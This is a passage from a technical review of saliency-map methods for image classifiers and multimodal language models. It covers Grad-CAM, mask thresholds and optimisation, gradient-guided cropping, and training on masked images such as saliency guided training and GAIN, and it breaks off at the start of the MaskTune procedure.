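Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Such a layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a small array recording how strongly one learned feature is present at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its features are the most closely related to object parts while still having positions. For each feature map A^k, they averaged the gradient over the map's Z positions to get a weight:

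α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂f/∂A^k_ij

They then added up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The ReLU comes after the sum, so features that count against the class can cancel features that count for it. Suppose two features both have a value of 1 at some position, with weights of 2 and −3. Their weighted sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Applying the ReLU to each term before adding would give 2, and the position would appear to support the class. Selvaraju and colleagues kept only positive values because they expected negative positions to belong to other classes. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less accurately.

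The map is coarse because the network's arrays are smaller in deeper layers. For VGG, a standard network that takes 224 × 224 images, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 positions, so each one covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels. For ResNet-50, the map is only 7 × 7. An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the resulting maps were much worse at separating classes.

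Eshghi and colleagues still list low resolution as a recurring weakness of this family of methods. One response is LayerCAM, which applies a sign rule to features. It uses the positive gradient at each position instead of one average weight per feature map, so it can draw finer detail from earlier layers. Another response, used by Selvaraju and colleagues, is to enlarge the Grad-CAM map and multiply it by a pixel-level map, which adds fine detail to the object that Grad-CAM locates.

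### Thresholds

A thresholding rule turns the gradient map into a mask. Some rules produce only zeros and ones, while others produce values in between, which blend a pixel with its fill. The table shows five rules applied to the same eight gradients.

| Pixel | Gradient | Above zero | Top 50% by absolute value | At least 15% of the maximum | Sigmoid | Quantile of absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
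| A | 5.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| E | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| F | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| G | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| H | −4.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Only A and B pass all three yes-or-no rules. The sign mask treats E the same as A, although E's gradient is fifty times smaller and a slight change to the image could make it negative. The sign mask also drops H, the second most influential pixel. Keeping the top half of pixels by absolute value retains H and fixes the mask's area in advance, which makes masks easier to compare. The drawback is that the area stays the same whether the object fills the picture or occupies one corner.

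Setting the cutoff at a fraction of the map's maximum lets the mask's area vary. Selvaraju and colleagues kept positions with at least 15% of the maximum when they used Grad-CAM to draw boxes around objects. Here that cutoff is 0.75, which keeps A, B and C. But the cutoff depends heavily on a single pixel. If A's gradient were 50, the cutoff would rise to 7.5 and only A would remain, while the other two yes-or-no masks would not change. Pixel gradients often have such outliers, and Smilkov and colleagues capped their maps at the 99th percentile to stop a few extreme values from turning the rest of the picture black. The same cap would make this cutoff more stable.

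The sigmoid, m = 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)), is a soft version of the sign mask. Some training methods use it because it changes smoothly with the gradient. The table uses T = 1. If every gradient were a hundred times smaller, all eight mask values would lie between 0.49 and 0.52, and the result would be a nearly even blend of the whole image and the fill. Dividing T by a hundred too would restore the original values. As T approaches zero, the sigmoid becomes the sign mask.

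A quantile transform replaces each value with its rank, scaled to between 0 and 1. The largest gradient gets 1 however large it is, so outliers have no special effect. The average mask value is always about one half, even if only a few pixels matter.

### Enlarging the map and filling the gaps

A 14 × 14 map must be enlarged sixteenfold in each direction to cover a 224 × 224 image. Selvaraju and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which draws a gradual slope between neighbouring values, when they combined their map with a pixel-level one. The order of enlarging and thresholding affects the outline. If one position has a value of 1 and its neighbour has 0, thresholding first and then copying each value into a square puts the edge of the mask 8 pixels from the centre of the first square. Interpolating first and then applying a 15% threshold puts it 13.6 pixels away. Interpolation adds no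 information about where within a square the evidence lies, although the smoother outline may look more precise.

The last step is to choose a fill. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, warn that each usual way of removing evidence also introduces some. For instance, a green patch may suggest grass and make "giraffe" more likely. Blur introduces less, but it leaves much of the evidence in scenes that are already smooth, such as seashores and mountains. Qi and colleagues found that the blur in an earlier study didn't always reduce the network's confidence to zero, so they used a stronger one. An unfamiliar fill can also distort the prediction, so the choice of fill affects any test of the mask.

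### Optimising the mask itself

The methods so far choose in advance the images at which to compute gradients. Fong and Vedaldi instead applied a mask, computed the gradient on the masked image, adjusted the mask and repeated the cycle 300 times. They looked for the smallest deletion that makes the network stop recognising an object, by minimising

f(x′) + λ₁ Σ_u (1 − m_u) + λ₂ Σ_u |∇m_u|^β

where x′ is the masked image, f is the probability of the class, and u runs over the locations. The λ₁ term penalises the amount of image removed. The λ₂ term, called total variation, penalises differences ∇m between neighbouring mask values. Fong and Vedaldi used β = 3, which makes soft edges much cheaper than hard ones: a single jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, while four steps of 0.25 add only 0.06.

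The removed region is the explanation here, so the important pixels are those where m is close to 0. Fong and Vedaldi also described the reverse problem of finding the smallest region that preserves the score.

For a linear classifier without the smoothness penalty, this search removes exactly those pixels whose gradient × (input − fill) exceeds λ₁. In the earlier four-pixel example with black fill, the products were 1.8, −0.8, 0.05 and 0, so λ₁ = 0.1 removes only pixel 1, and λ₁ = 0.01 removes pixels 1 and 3. In a deep network, the products change as the mask changes, so later steps can respond to earlier removals. Batched Gradient SIS applies the same idea to whole pixels, removing them in batches and recomputing the gradient each time.

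In a picture that the network labelled "chocolate sauce" with a probability of 0.610, one of Fong and Vedaldi's masks marked a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring a box around the jar lowered the probability to 0.351, while blurring a box based on the mask lowered it to 0.015. Fong and Vedaldi suggested that the training photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, and this appeared to be true when they looked through some of the photographs.

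### Why unconstrained optimisation finds artefacts

A mask can lower a class probability without removing the object. A mask with a separate value for each location in a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 adjustable numbers, and gradient descent can combine them into fine patterns that no photograph contains. The network was not trained to respond sensibly to such patterns. The size penalty does little to prevent them, because lowering every mask value by 1% incurs the same penalty as removing 1% of the pixels completely, even though a person might not notice the 1% reduction in the picture.

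Fong and Vedaldi optimised a mask for a photograph of a maypole, using a constant fill. The mask added sharp shapes to the sky and left the pole uncovered, but the probability of "maypole" still fell from 0.957 to zero. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask whose effect on a picture of a tabby cat is almost invisible, yet the network no longer recognises the cat. Such masks reveal a weakness in the network, but they don't show what it relies on in ordinary photographs.

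The usual remedies restrict the patterns a mask can form. Fong and Vedaldi optimised a mask of only 28 × 28 values, then enlarged and blurred it. They also penalised roughness, and randomly shifted the image by a few pixels so that the mask couldn't depend on exact alignment. They preferred blur as a fill because constant colours and noise create sharp contrasts more easily.

### Integrated gradients as a search direction

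Mask optimisation is slow, and it can stop at a poor solution from which no small change helps. Qi and colleagues addressed both problems with a method called I-GOS. They kept the size and smoothness penalties but replaced the gradient of the score with an average over progressively weaker versions of the mask:

(1/S) Σ_s ∂f(x′ with mask (s/S)m)/∂m, for s = 1 to S, with S usually 20

At m = 0 the image is entirely blurred and the score is close to its minimum, so the search already has a good direction to follow. Each step uses this direction by averaging the gradient over masks between the current one and m = 0. A follow-up, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), describes the procedure as lowering the score at several degrees of blur at once.

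The averaging doesn't always help. Qi and colleagues proved that for a quadratic function whose minimum is at the baseline, the averaged gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by (S + 1)/(2S), or 0.525 when S is 20. The two gradients point in the same direction, so any benefit has to come from more complicated curvature.

They compared I-GOS with Fong and Vedaldi's method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using deletion and insertion scores based on the class probability. A lower deletion score is better, as before. The insertion score is measured as pixels are restored to a blurred image, highest-ranked first, so higher is better. For full-resolution maps of ResNet-50, I-GOS scored 0.042 on deletion and 0.585 on insertion, compared with 0.047 and 0.496 for Fong and Vedaldi's method. It took 6 seconds per image instead of 17, partly because a search for the best step length reduced the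 number of steps to about 13. Integrated Gradients alone took less than a second but scored 0.091 on deletion and 0.292 on insertion.

Qi and colleagues also switched off individual safeguards, this time with the VGG19 network, including the smoothness penalty and the random noise added to the image at each point in the average, much as in SmoothGrad.

| Version of I-GOS | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 28 × 28 |
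|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| No smoothness penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| No added noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |

At full resolution, removing the smoothness penalty improves the deletion score slightly but makes the insertion score much worse. This fits the expected effect of artefacts, which can destroy a prediction without containing anything that supports it. Insertion worsens much less at 28 × 28, where the mask has fewer values to adjust. A good deletion score is therefore weak evidence that a mask optimised for deletion has found the pixels that support the prediction.

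I-GOS has no proof of convergence, and it usually did badly when the network's prediction was wrong or its confidence was below 0.01. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers*, its successor, iGOS++, raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% at both 28 × 28 and 224 × 224.

### Training a network to produce masks

Dabkowski and Gal avoided a new search for every image by training a second network to produce the masks. It receives an image and a class, and its training minimises

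λ₁ TV(m) + λ₂ mean(m) − log f(x′) + λ₃ f(x″)^λ₄

In this formula, m is 1 where the evidence is, TV is the smoothness penalty, x′ is the image with only the marked region kept, and x″ is the image with that region removed. The classifier should recognise the class in x′ and fail to recognise it in x″. The exponent λ₄, set to 0.3, keeps the penalty for x″ sizeable even when the class probability is already small. For example, a probability of 0.01 still contributes 0.25 before the weighting by λ₃.

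Two details of the training made a large difference. When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct class, the mask network learned to ignore the class and mark the most prominent object. So in 30% of cases they supplied a false class and penalised any mask. They also chose the fill at random, using a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the network couldn't adapt its masks to one kind of fill.

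After training on 250,000 images, the network produced masks for more than a hundred images per second without computing further gradients. However, each classifier needs its own mask network. The masks also reflect patterns learned from many images, which makes artefacts harder to produce but could hide something unusual about a single prediction.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, compared many versions of this approach. A simple, well-tuned version located objects better than many more complicated ones, and the best results came from combining an objective for the kept region with one for the removed region. Using only the objective for the removed region with a fixed classifier worked very badly, which fits the evidence on artefacts. Continuing to train the classifier on masked images improved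 the masks, but Phang and colleagues point out that such masks mark what any classifier might use. Studying one particular classifier requires keeping it fixed and accepting a greater risk of artefacts.

### Starting the search from a gradient

A gradient map can also give mask optimisation a better starting point. Earlier methods start with a mask of all ones or with uniform values that ignore the image. *Start Smart* (Uendes, Yu and Hoogendoorn, 2025) instead introduces StartGrad, which takes the absolute gradient of the predicted class's probability, keeps the largest value across the colour channels, and applies the quantile transform. Uendes, Yu and Hoogendoorn chose this transform because absolute gradients are heavily skewed, with many tiny values and a few large ones.

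The methods Uendes and colleagues tested look for a small mask that preserves the prediction. The objective is the change in the prediction, called the distortion, plus λ times the sum of the mask values. They give two propositions about the objective's value at the start of the search. The first is that StartGrad does at least as well as a random uniform mask. Both masks average one half, so their size penalties are equal. StartGrad should cause less distortion because it protects the pixels with large gradients.

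That argument assumes the classifier is linear in a small neighbourhood of the image, but a mask that averages one half replaces about half of the image's content with noise, which is a large change. The inequality can also fail for a linear classifier, because the effect of removing a pixel depends on how far its value is from the fill as well as on its gradient. Suppose the noise is spread evenly within 0.1 of the average brightness. Pixel 1 has a gradient of 1 and is 0.2 brighter than average, while pixel 2 has a gradient of 2 and is average. Replacing pixel 1 changes the score by 0.2 on average, and replacing pixel 2 changes it by 0.1. StartGrad keeps pixel 2 and removes pixel 1, for a distortion of 0.2. A random uniform mask has an expected distortion of at most 0.15.

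The second proposition is that StartGrad beats a mask of all ones when λ is large enough. For the probability of a single class and an image with d mask values, λ has to be at least 2/d, because halving the mask lowers the penalty by λd/2 and a probability can't change by more than 1. The argument is sound, but it doesn't depend on gradients, and Uendes and colleagues acknowledge that it also holds for a uniform mask.

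The experiments are better evidence than the propositions. Uendes and colleagues used 500 ImageNet photographs and scored each mask by dividing the share of the class probability it retained by the share of the image it retained. For a pixel mask based on Fong and Vedaldi's method, with ResNet-18 as the classifier, StartGrad's median lead over the all-ones start was 2.1 points after 50 steps. After 300 steps, when a typical score was about 66, the lead was 0.3 points and not statistically significant. With VGG16, StartGrad still led by 1.7 points at the end.

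The large speed-ups came from ShearletX, a method that masks the coefficients of edge-like patterns instead of pixels. With StartGrad, it took about 45 steps to match the score that the all-ones start reached in 300, a speed-up of 6.7 times. On VGG16 it took 33 steps, or 9.1 times fewer. Other ways of measuring the score gave speed-ups between about 3 and 9. These speed-ups are measured in optimisation steps and exclude the time to compute the starting mask, which averaged 1.3 seconds for ShearletX and 3.6 seconds for the pixel mask on a laptop.

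Uendes and colleagues also found, using a method that masks wavelet coefficients, that the location of the large gradients matters. When they shuffled the gradients, StartGrad did no better than a uniform start. When they reversed the ranking, the search started badly and didn't recover. They didn't compare StartGrad with a start based on gradient × (input − fill), which the linear analysis suggests would work better for pixels.

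*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies starting points for a search that uses no gradients. The search divides an image into 64 regions and ranks them greedily, at each step adding the region that raises the class probability most. A greedy ranking can miss two regions that are useful only together, like the two inputs of the minimum function above. The paper's main method, TRACE, draws random masks with a fixed number of regions, runs the network on each one, and shifts the sampling towards regions that appear often in the best masks. The ranking then starts from the best mask found. A simpler method, CoPAIR, groups the regions into larger blocks and tests the blocks singly and in pairs.

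For CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained on images and text, starting with TRACE raised the insertion score on correctly classified images from 0.843 to 0.868. On ResNet-101, the score rose less, from 0.841 to 0.848, and the number of network runs fell from about 4,080 to 3,730 per image, but the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. Gu and colleagues had guided the search using only the probability from the kept regions, so it could miss regions whose removal would hurt the prediction. TRACE also requires the user to choose the number of regions in advance, and its results vary slightly from run to run.

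## Feeding the masked image back to the model

Masking adds no information to an image, so feeding the masked copy back to a network with fixed weights can help only by removing distractions. An enlarged crop from the full-size photograph can also restore some of the detail lost when the network shrinks its input, as many networks do. During training, masked copies can also change what the network relies on.

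### Switching off neurons and looking again

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention and Saliency Detection*, masked a network's neurons instead of the image's pixels. Lateral inhibition is a process in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, and it sharpens contrast in animal vision. Their version works on a trained classifier such as VGG16 and leaves its weights alone:

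1. Run the image forward, pick a class, and backpropagate its score to every ReLU layer.
2. At each position in a layer, take the largest gradient among the channels, then normalise the resulting map.
3. Compare each position with its neighbours, and set every channel to zero at the positions that lose.
4. Run the image forward again with those neurons held at zero, and backpropagate the class score a second time.
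5. Add up the new gradients over the channels of each layer, enlarge these maps to the size of the image, and combine them.

In step 3, a position with value x survives if

x > 0.1 exp(−x̄) + 0.9 Σ_u d_u exp(−d_u) max(0, x_u − x)

where x̄ is the average value in a square neighbourhood seven positions wide, x_u is the value of neighbour u, and d_u is its distance as a fraction of the neighbourhood's width. The first term is smaller where the whole neighbourhood has strong gradients, which protects the inside of an object. The second suppresses a position next to much stronger ones. For instance, a position with a value of 0.15 and a neighbourhood average of 0.1 faces a first term of 0.09 and survives if no neighbour is stronger. One neighbour that is stronger by 0.4, at a distance of 0.5, adds 0.11 to the threshold and switches the position off.

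Cao and colleagues also displayed a sign mask of the input pixels, setting those with positive gradients to one and all others to zero. In a photograph of a dog right beside a person, the mask highlighted whichever of the two they chose as the class. Inhibition probably helps the sign rule because a pixel that affects the score only through switched-off neurons has a gradient of exactly zero, whereas in an ordinary network it might have a tiny gradient of either sign.

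The Pointing Game tests a map by counting a hit when its highest point falls on an object of the chosen class. On 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, VGG16's plain gradient scored 76.0% and the version with lateral inhibition scored 85.3%. Always pointing at the centre of the photograph scored 69.5%. The gap between the plain gradient and the version with inhibition was wider on photographs where the object was small and shared the scene with other kinds of object. There, the plain gradient scored 56.8% and the version with inhibition scored 70.0%.

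The exact inhibition formula seems to matter less than having some suppression. On HKU-IS, a set of photographs with outlined objects, Cao and colleagues measured how well the maps matched the outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.510 without inhibition and 0.841 with the full method. A simple substitute, which smoothed each layer's gradient map and cut it off at its mean, reached 0.759. Cao and colleagues didn't report whether the second pass classified images more accurately than the first.

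### Choosing a crop for a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) showed in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* that such models struggle with small details. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, LLaVA-1.5 got 50.7% right when the relevant text covered at least 5% of the photograph, but only 39.4% when it covered less than 0.5%. LLaVA-1.5 is a 2023 model that shrinks each image to 336 × 336 pixels.

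When Zhang and colleagues added an enlarged crop around the text, using human-drawn boxes, accuracy on the small text rose to 70.0%. GPT-4o improved from 65.8% to 75.6% in the same test. The question and the original image stayed the same, so the experiment shows that text size was part of the cause.

The models' transformer attention was usually on the right place even when their answers were wrong. In most layers, attention inside the correct box was higher than the average for boxes of the same size elsewhere in the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore used three methods to choose a crop automatically from the model's internal signals.

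**Relative attention** divides the model's attention to each image region when answering the question by its attention to the same region when asked for a general description of the image. This removes regions that attract attention whatever the question. It needs an extra forward pass but no gradient.

**Gradient-weighted attention** starts from the probability p of the most likely first word (or part of a word) of the answer. One backward pass gives the derivative of log p with respect to each attention weight A, and the method computes

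A × max(0, ∂ log p / ∂A)

Zhang and colleagues applied a sign rule to attention, discarding negative gradients because more attention to those places would make the model less certain. The rule is better justified for attention than for pixels, because an attention weight of zero means the model takes nothing from that place. A positive gradient on a large attention weight therefore suggests that the place supports the model's answer, as it does for the late-layer features in Grad-CAM.

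The pixel gradient method takes the derivative of log p with respect to the image and combines the three colours by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which discards the sign. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the gradient was sometimes large in blank areas such as blue sky, so they multiplied it by a mask of the image's edges. Because this mask is based on the image's structure instead of the model's behaviour, it makes the map a weaker guide to what the model used.

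Each method then averages or arranges its values into a grid and slides windows of several sizes across it. For each size, it finds the position with the largest total. It picks the size whose best window stands out most from the adjacent windows, a rule meant to avoid crops that are too tight or too loose. The model receives the enlarged crop together with the whole image, so it keeps the context.

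The table shows percent accuracy on TextVQA and on V*, a set of 191 questions about details in very large photographs. The last column shows the extra time each question takes on a graphics processor.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | LLaVA-1.5, V* | InstructBLIP, TextVQA | InstructBLIP, V* | Extra time, LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 47.8 | 42.4 | 33.5 | 35.6 | none |
| Relative attention | 55.2 | 62.3 | 45.4 | 42.4 | 1.16 s |
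| Gradient-weighted attention | 56.1 | 57.1 | 45.7 | 37.7 | 0.89 s |
| Pixel gradient | 51.7 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 37.2 | 2.36 s |

All three methods helped, but the pixel gradient helped least and took longest. On V*, it helped InstructBLIP answer only three more questions correctly. Gradient-weighted attention was slightly better than relative attention on TextVQA and worse on V*, so the gradient gave no consistent advantage over attention alone. On general question sets, where most objects are large, cropping changed accuracy only slightly, usually for the better.

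The extra time doesn't grow with the length of the answer, because the methods need only the first word to choose a crop. For V*, Zhang and colleagues also split each photograph into blocks and computed a map for every block, which takes further passes. Without this step, relative attention scored 47.6% with LLaVA-1.5 instead of 62.3%, because a single map of a shrunken photograph can't show where details were if shrinking removed them.

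### Gradient-guided crops in 2026

Gröpl, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, based the crop on the model's uncertainty. They computed the entropy of its prediction for the first word of the answer,

H = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y)

which is high when many words are about equally likely. They then backpropagated H to the image tokens, the lists of numbers that represent patches of the image inside the language model. The length of a token's gradient is its importance, so a patch that would make the model more certain counts the same as one that would make it less certain.

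The method smooths this map, thresholds it, and groups the remaining patches into connected regions. It crops the two regions with the largest total importance, then repeats the process on the crops. It stops when the important patches become more scattered, which suggests that zooming in further would lose useful context.

| Model | TextVQA, before | TextVQA, after | V*, before | V*, after | DocVQA, before | DocVQA, after |
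|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 46.1 | 56.0 | 22.3 | 33.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 65.8 | 68.0 | 57.6 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 59.5 | 74.3 | 47.6 | 67.5 | 58.7 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.8 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

DocVQA contains questions about scanned documents, whose answers can depend on several parts of a page. For LLaVA-1.6, adding one region lowered the DocVQA score from 64.9 to 61.3, while adding two raised it to 65.1. Cropping also lowered Qwen2.5-VL's scores on some general questions, from 61.0% to 59.5% on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations, and from 67.8% to 66.9% on RealWorldQA.

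Using entropy seems to matter little. When Gröpl and colleagues differentiated the log probability of the most likely word, as Zhang and colleagues had done, LLaVA-1.6 scored 73.29% on V* instead of 73.30%. Other parts of the method probably account for more of its success, such as taking the gradient at the image tokens instead of the pixels, or cropping more than one region. Gröpl and colleagues show examples of diffuse pixel gradients and compact token gradients, but they don't compare the two numerically.

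The full version of the earlier cropping method, by Zhang and colleagues, scored 62.3% on V* with LLaVA-1.5, compared with 56.0% for Gröpl and colleagues' method. Gröpl and colleagues list the earlier method at 47.6%, which is the score Zhang and colleagues reported without splitting the photograph into blocks. The earlier method also did better on TextVQA with both LLaVA models, even though its crops overlapped less with the correct boxes (0.14 compared with 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1), so a tighter crop doesn't guarantee a better answer.

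ZoomEye uses no gradients and instead searches an image by repeatedly zooming in and checking the model's confidence. In Gröpl and colleagues' comparison on LLaVA-1.5, it scored 72.3% on V*, far above the entropy method. It scored 46.7% on TextVQA, barely better than no crop, and 24.6 on DocVQA.

The repeated passes also take time. The full entropy method took about 3.0 to 3.4 seconds per question on RealWorldQA, depending on the model, and a single round took 1.0 to 2.0 seconds. In a separate timing, LLaVA-1.6 took 0.48 seconds without the method and 4.80 seconds with it.

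Other recent work combines gradients with attention or compares the two. *Head-Aware Visual Cropping* (2026) first selects the attention heads (parallel attention units) that best locate text in a diagnostic task. It then narrows the selection for each question, partly based on how sensitive the answer is to each head. *InCue* (2026) compared cropping methods on three benchmarks and found that crop size strongly affected accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' method, tuned for its best attention layer and crop size, averaged 66.8%. A method listed as EGG, evidently entropy-gradient grounding, averaged 65.2%, and *InCue*'s own crop averaged 68.3%.

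### When a crop doesn't help

A crop can mislead the model by making one detail too prominent. In an example from *LookWise* (2026), the question is which action a road sign prohibits, and the correct answer is "speeding". Adding an enlarged crop of the words "SLOW DOWN" leads the model to answer "slow down". In another example, the crop shows nothing that the model couldn't already see. *LookWise* found that extra detail helped mainly when the model was unsure of its first answer, which suggests cropping only in those cases.

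A model may also ignore the crop. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) tested models that choose when to crop, replacing their crops with either the correct region or random noise. The results suggested that when the full image is detailed enough, a model tends to answer from it and make little use of the crop. This fits the idea that crops help by restoring lost detail. It also means that an improvement after cropping doesn't by itself show that the map highlighted the right evidence. A random crop of the same size would be a useful control.

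Zhang and colleagues' method crops only one region, and they found it particularly hard to improve answers to questions about counting and relations between objects. The model must still interpret even a perfect crop, and Gröpl and colleagues show cases where it misread a close-up of exactly the right place.

### What training on masked images rewards

In training, the effect depends on which pixels the mask removes and what the network must do with the remaining pixels. Suppose cues a and b both predict a class, a network's score is 2a + 0.5b, and each cue equals 1.

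Masking b, the cue with the smaller gradient, lowers the score from 2.5 to 2. If the training penalises this change, it pushes b's weight towards zero, and the network relies even more on a. Masking a lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5, and if the network must still recognise the class, training raises b's weight.

Neither approach is better in general. If a is a cow and b is the grass around it, masking b removes a distraction. If a is the grass and b is the cow, masking b strengthens the network's reliance on the grass, while masking a could teach it to recognise the cow.

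### Saliency guided training

Ismail and colleagues proposed masking the pixels with low gradients in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021). For every batch of training images, the procedure is:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input pixels.
2. Rank the pixels by gradient and mask a fixed share of them, starting from the lowest.
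3. Run both the original image x and the masked image x̃ through the network.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss

L = L_class(f(x), y) + λ KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

In this formula, f gives the class probabilities and y is the correct class. L_class is the usual classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the second term. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

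KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The divergence is zero when the original and masked images give the same probabilities. If the original image gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the masked image gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. Training reduces the divergence by making the network less responsive to the masked pixels. A mask of zeros and ones changes in jumps, so this training treats the mask as a constant.

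The word "lowest" is ambiguous. The formula ranks gradients by signed value, which puts large negative gradients at the bottom, but the accompanying text describes gradients near zero as the uninformative ones. With the eight gradients used earlier to compare thresholds (5.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, −1.5 and −4.0), masking half the pixels by signed value removes the last four, including the pixel at −4.0, which has the second-largest influence on the score. Masking by absolute value instead removes the pixels at 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2.

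With the signed rule, training would therefore penalise the network for responding to a pixel that strongly affects the score. That pixel may well support the class, for example by being dark where the class requires darkness. Only the absolute rule matches the stated aim of removing noisy, uninformative gradients. Anyone reproducing the method needs to know which rule the code uses, because the two could produce networks that rely on different evidence.

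Ismail and colleagues found that the procedure reduced noise in the gradients while roughly preserving accuracy. The results were weak for LSTMs, which process a sequence one step at a time, and for transformers. Training on CIFAR-10 took 75 seconds per epoch, or pass through the training images, instead of 24. Tripling the time to 72 seconds would be expected, since each update needs three pairs of forward and backward passes instead of one. The first pair finds the mask, and the other two process the two images.

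A cleaner map from this procedure describes the retrained network, so it can't explain the predictions of an ordinary network already in use. The training also directly rewards the network for keeping its prediction when low-ranked pixels are removed, so the retrained network will tend to score better on a test that removes those same pixels.

### Blurred backgrounds and reinforcement learning

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Mask*, used lateral inhibition during training. Their main method masks gradients as they pass back through the network, so that about half of the positions in each affected layer don't contribute to the weight update. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, from 78.2% with ordinary training to 80.3%. When they chose the positions by gradient size alone, without comparing neighbours, accuracy was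 only 75.9%, so size alone was evidently a poor guide to which gradients to keep.

Jiang and colleagues also built a saliency map from the same calculation and used it to blur the low-scoring parts of some training images. After 30 more epochs on these images, a ResNet-50 did better on photographs with blurred backgrounds. They compared it with the same network before the extra training. A comparison with a network trained for as long on randomly blurred images would have shown how much the saliency map contributed.

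Bertoin and colleagues (2022) brought a version of saliency guided training to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. A Q-network estimates the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s, which in this case is an image. Saliency-guided Q-networks add the penalty

(Q(s, a) − Q(m ⊙ s, a))²

where the mask m keeps only the most salient pixels. The network therefore has to make the same estimate with the rest of the image removed. A second training task asks it to predict its own saliency mask from its internal features.

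Bertoin and colleagues wanted controllers that keep working when the background changes. In simulated control tasks, the method generalised to altered images better than earlier methods. The background usually has no effect on the reward, so a network that has learned the task should depend on it only slightly, and the penalty removes the remaining dependence. If the background happened to predict the reward during training, the same penalty could strengthen the network's dependence on it.

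### GAIN: erasing the region the network attends to

Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, started from the observation that saliency maps often cover only an object's most distinctive part, such as an animal's head. Their method, GAIN, erases the highlighted region and penalises the network if it still recognises the object. It begins with a Grad-CAM map A_c for class c, taken from the last convolutional layer. A sigmoid then turns the map into a soft mask, and the method subtracts the masked region from the image I:

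T(A_c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ω(A_c − σ)))

I*_c = I − T(A_c) ⊙ I

Here σ is the threshold and ω sets how sharp it is. With a threshold of 0.5 and ω = 10, for example, a map value of 0.8 erases 95% of a pixel's value and a map value of 0.2 erases 5%. The network, with the same weights, then scores the erased image. With s_c as the score of class c and n as the number of classes present in the image, the losses are

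L_am = (1/n) Σ_c s_c(I*_c)

L = L_class + α L_am

Li and colleagues set α to 1. Because the sigmoid is smooth, training can adjust the map itself by differentiating through the mask.

In the example with two cues, GAIN would erase a and penalise the remaining score of 0.5. The network can lower that score by extending its map to include b, as Li and colleagues intended, or by reducing b's weight, which would make it rely more on a. The loss also lacks a direct penalty for the size of the erased region, unlike the loss in Fong and Vedaldi's mask optimisation. Erasing the whole image would remove the object too, and only the classification loss discourages this, and only indirectly.

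Li and colleagues tested the maps on PASCAL VOC 2012, where the task is to label every pixel with its class. They used SEC, an existing method that learns to outline objects from rough location cues, and replaced its cues with GAIN's maps. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each class divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. The mIoU rose from 50.7% to 55.3% on the validation images and from 51.7% to 56.8% on the test images.

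The nearest competitor, AE-PSL, scored 55.0% and 55.7%. It also erases the highlighted region and looks for more, but in repeated steps, and it combines the resulting maps. Erasing therefore probably accounts for much of the gain over SEC, with a smaller benefit from making the map part of the training. A version of GAIN that also learned from 1,464 hand-drawn outlines reached 60.5% on validation.

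These results show that the maps became more useful for outlining objects, but not that they show what an ordinary classifier had used. GAIN also can't separate an object from its usual surroundings. If a network recognises boats partly by the water, erasing the boat leaves the water as evidence for "boat", so the loss encourages the map to spread over it. Li and colleagues proposed using hand-drawn outlines or boxes to direct the map in such cases.

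### MaskTune: hiding the first clue

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, also removed the most salient region, but they trained the network to give the correct answer without it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
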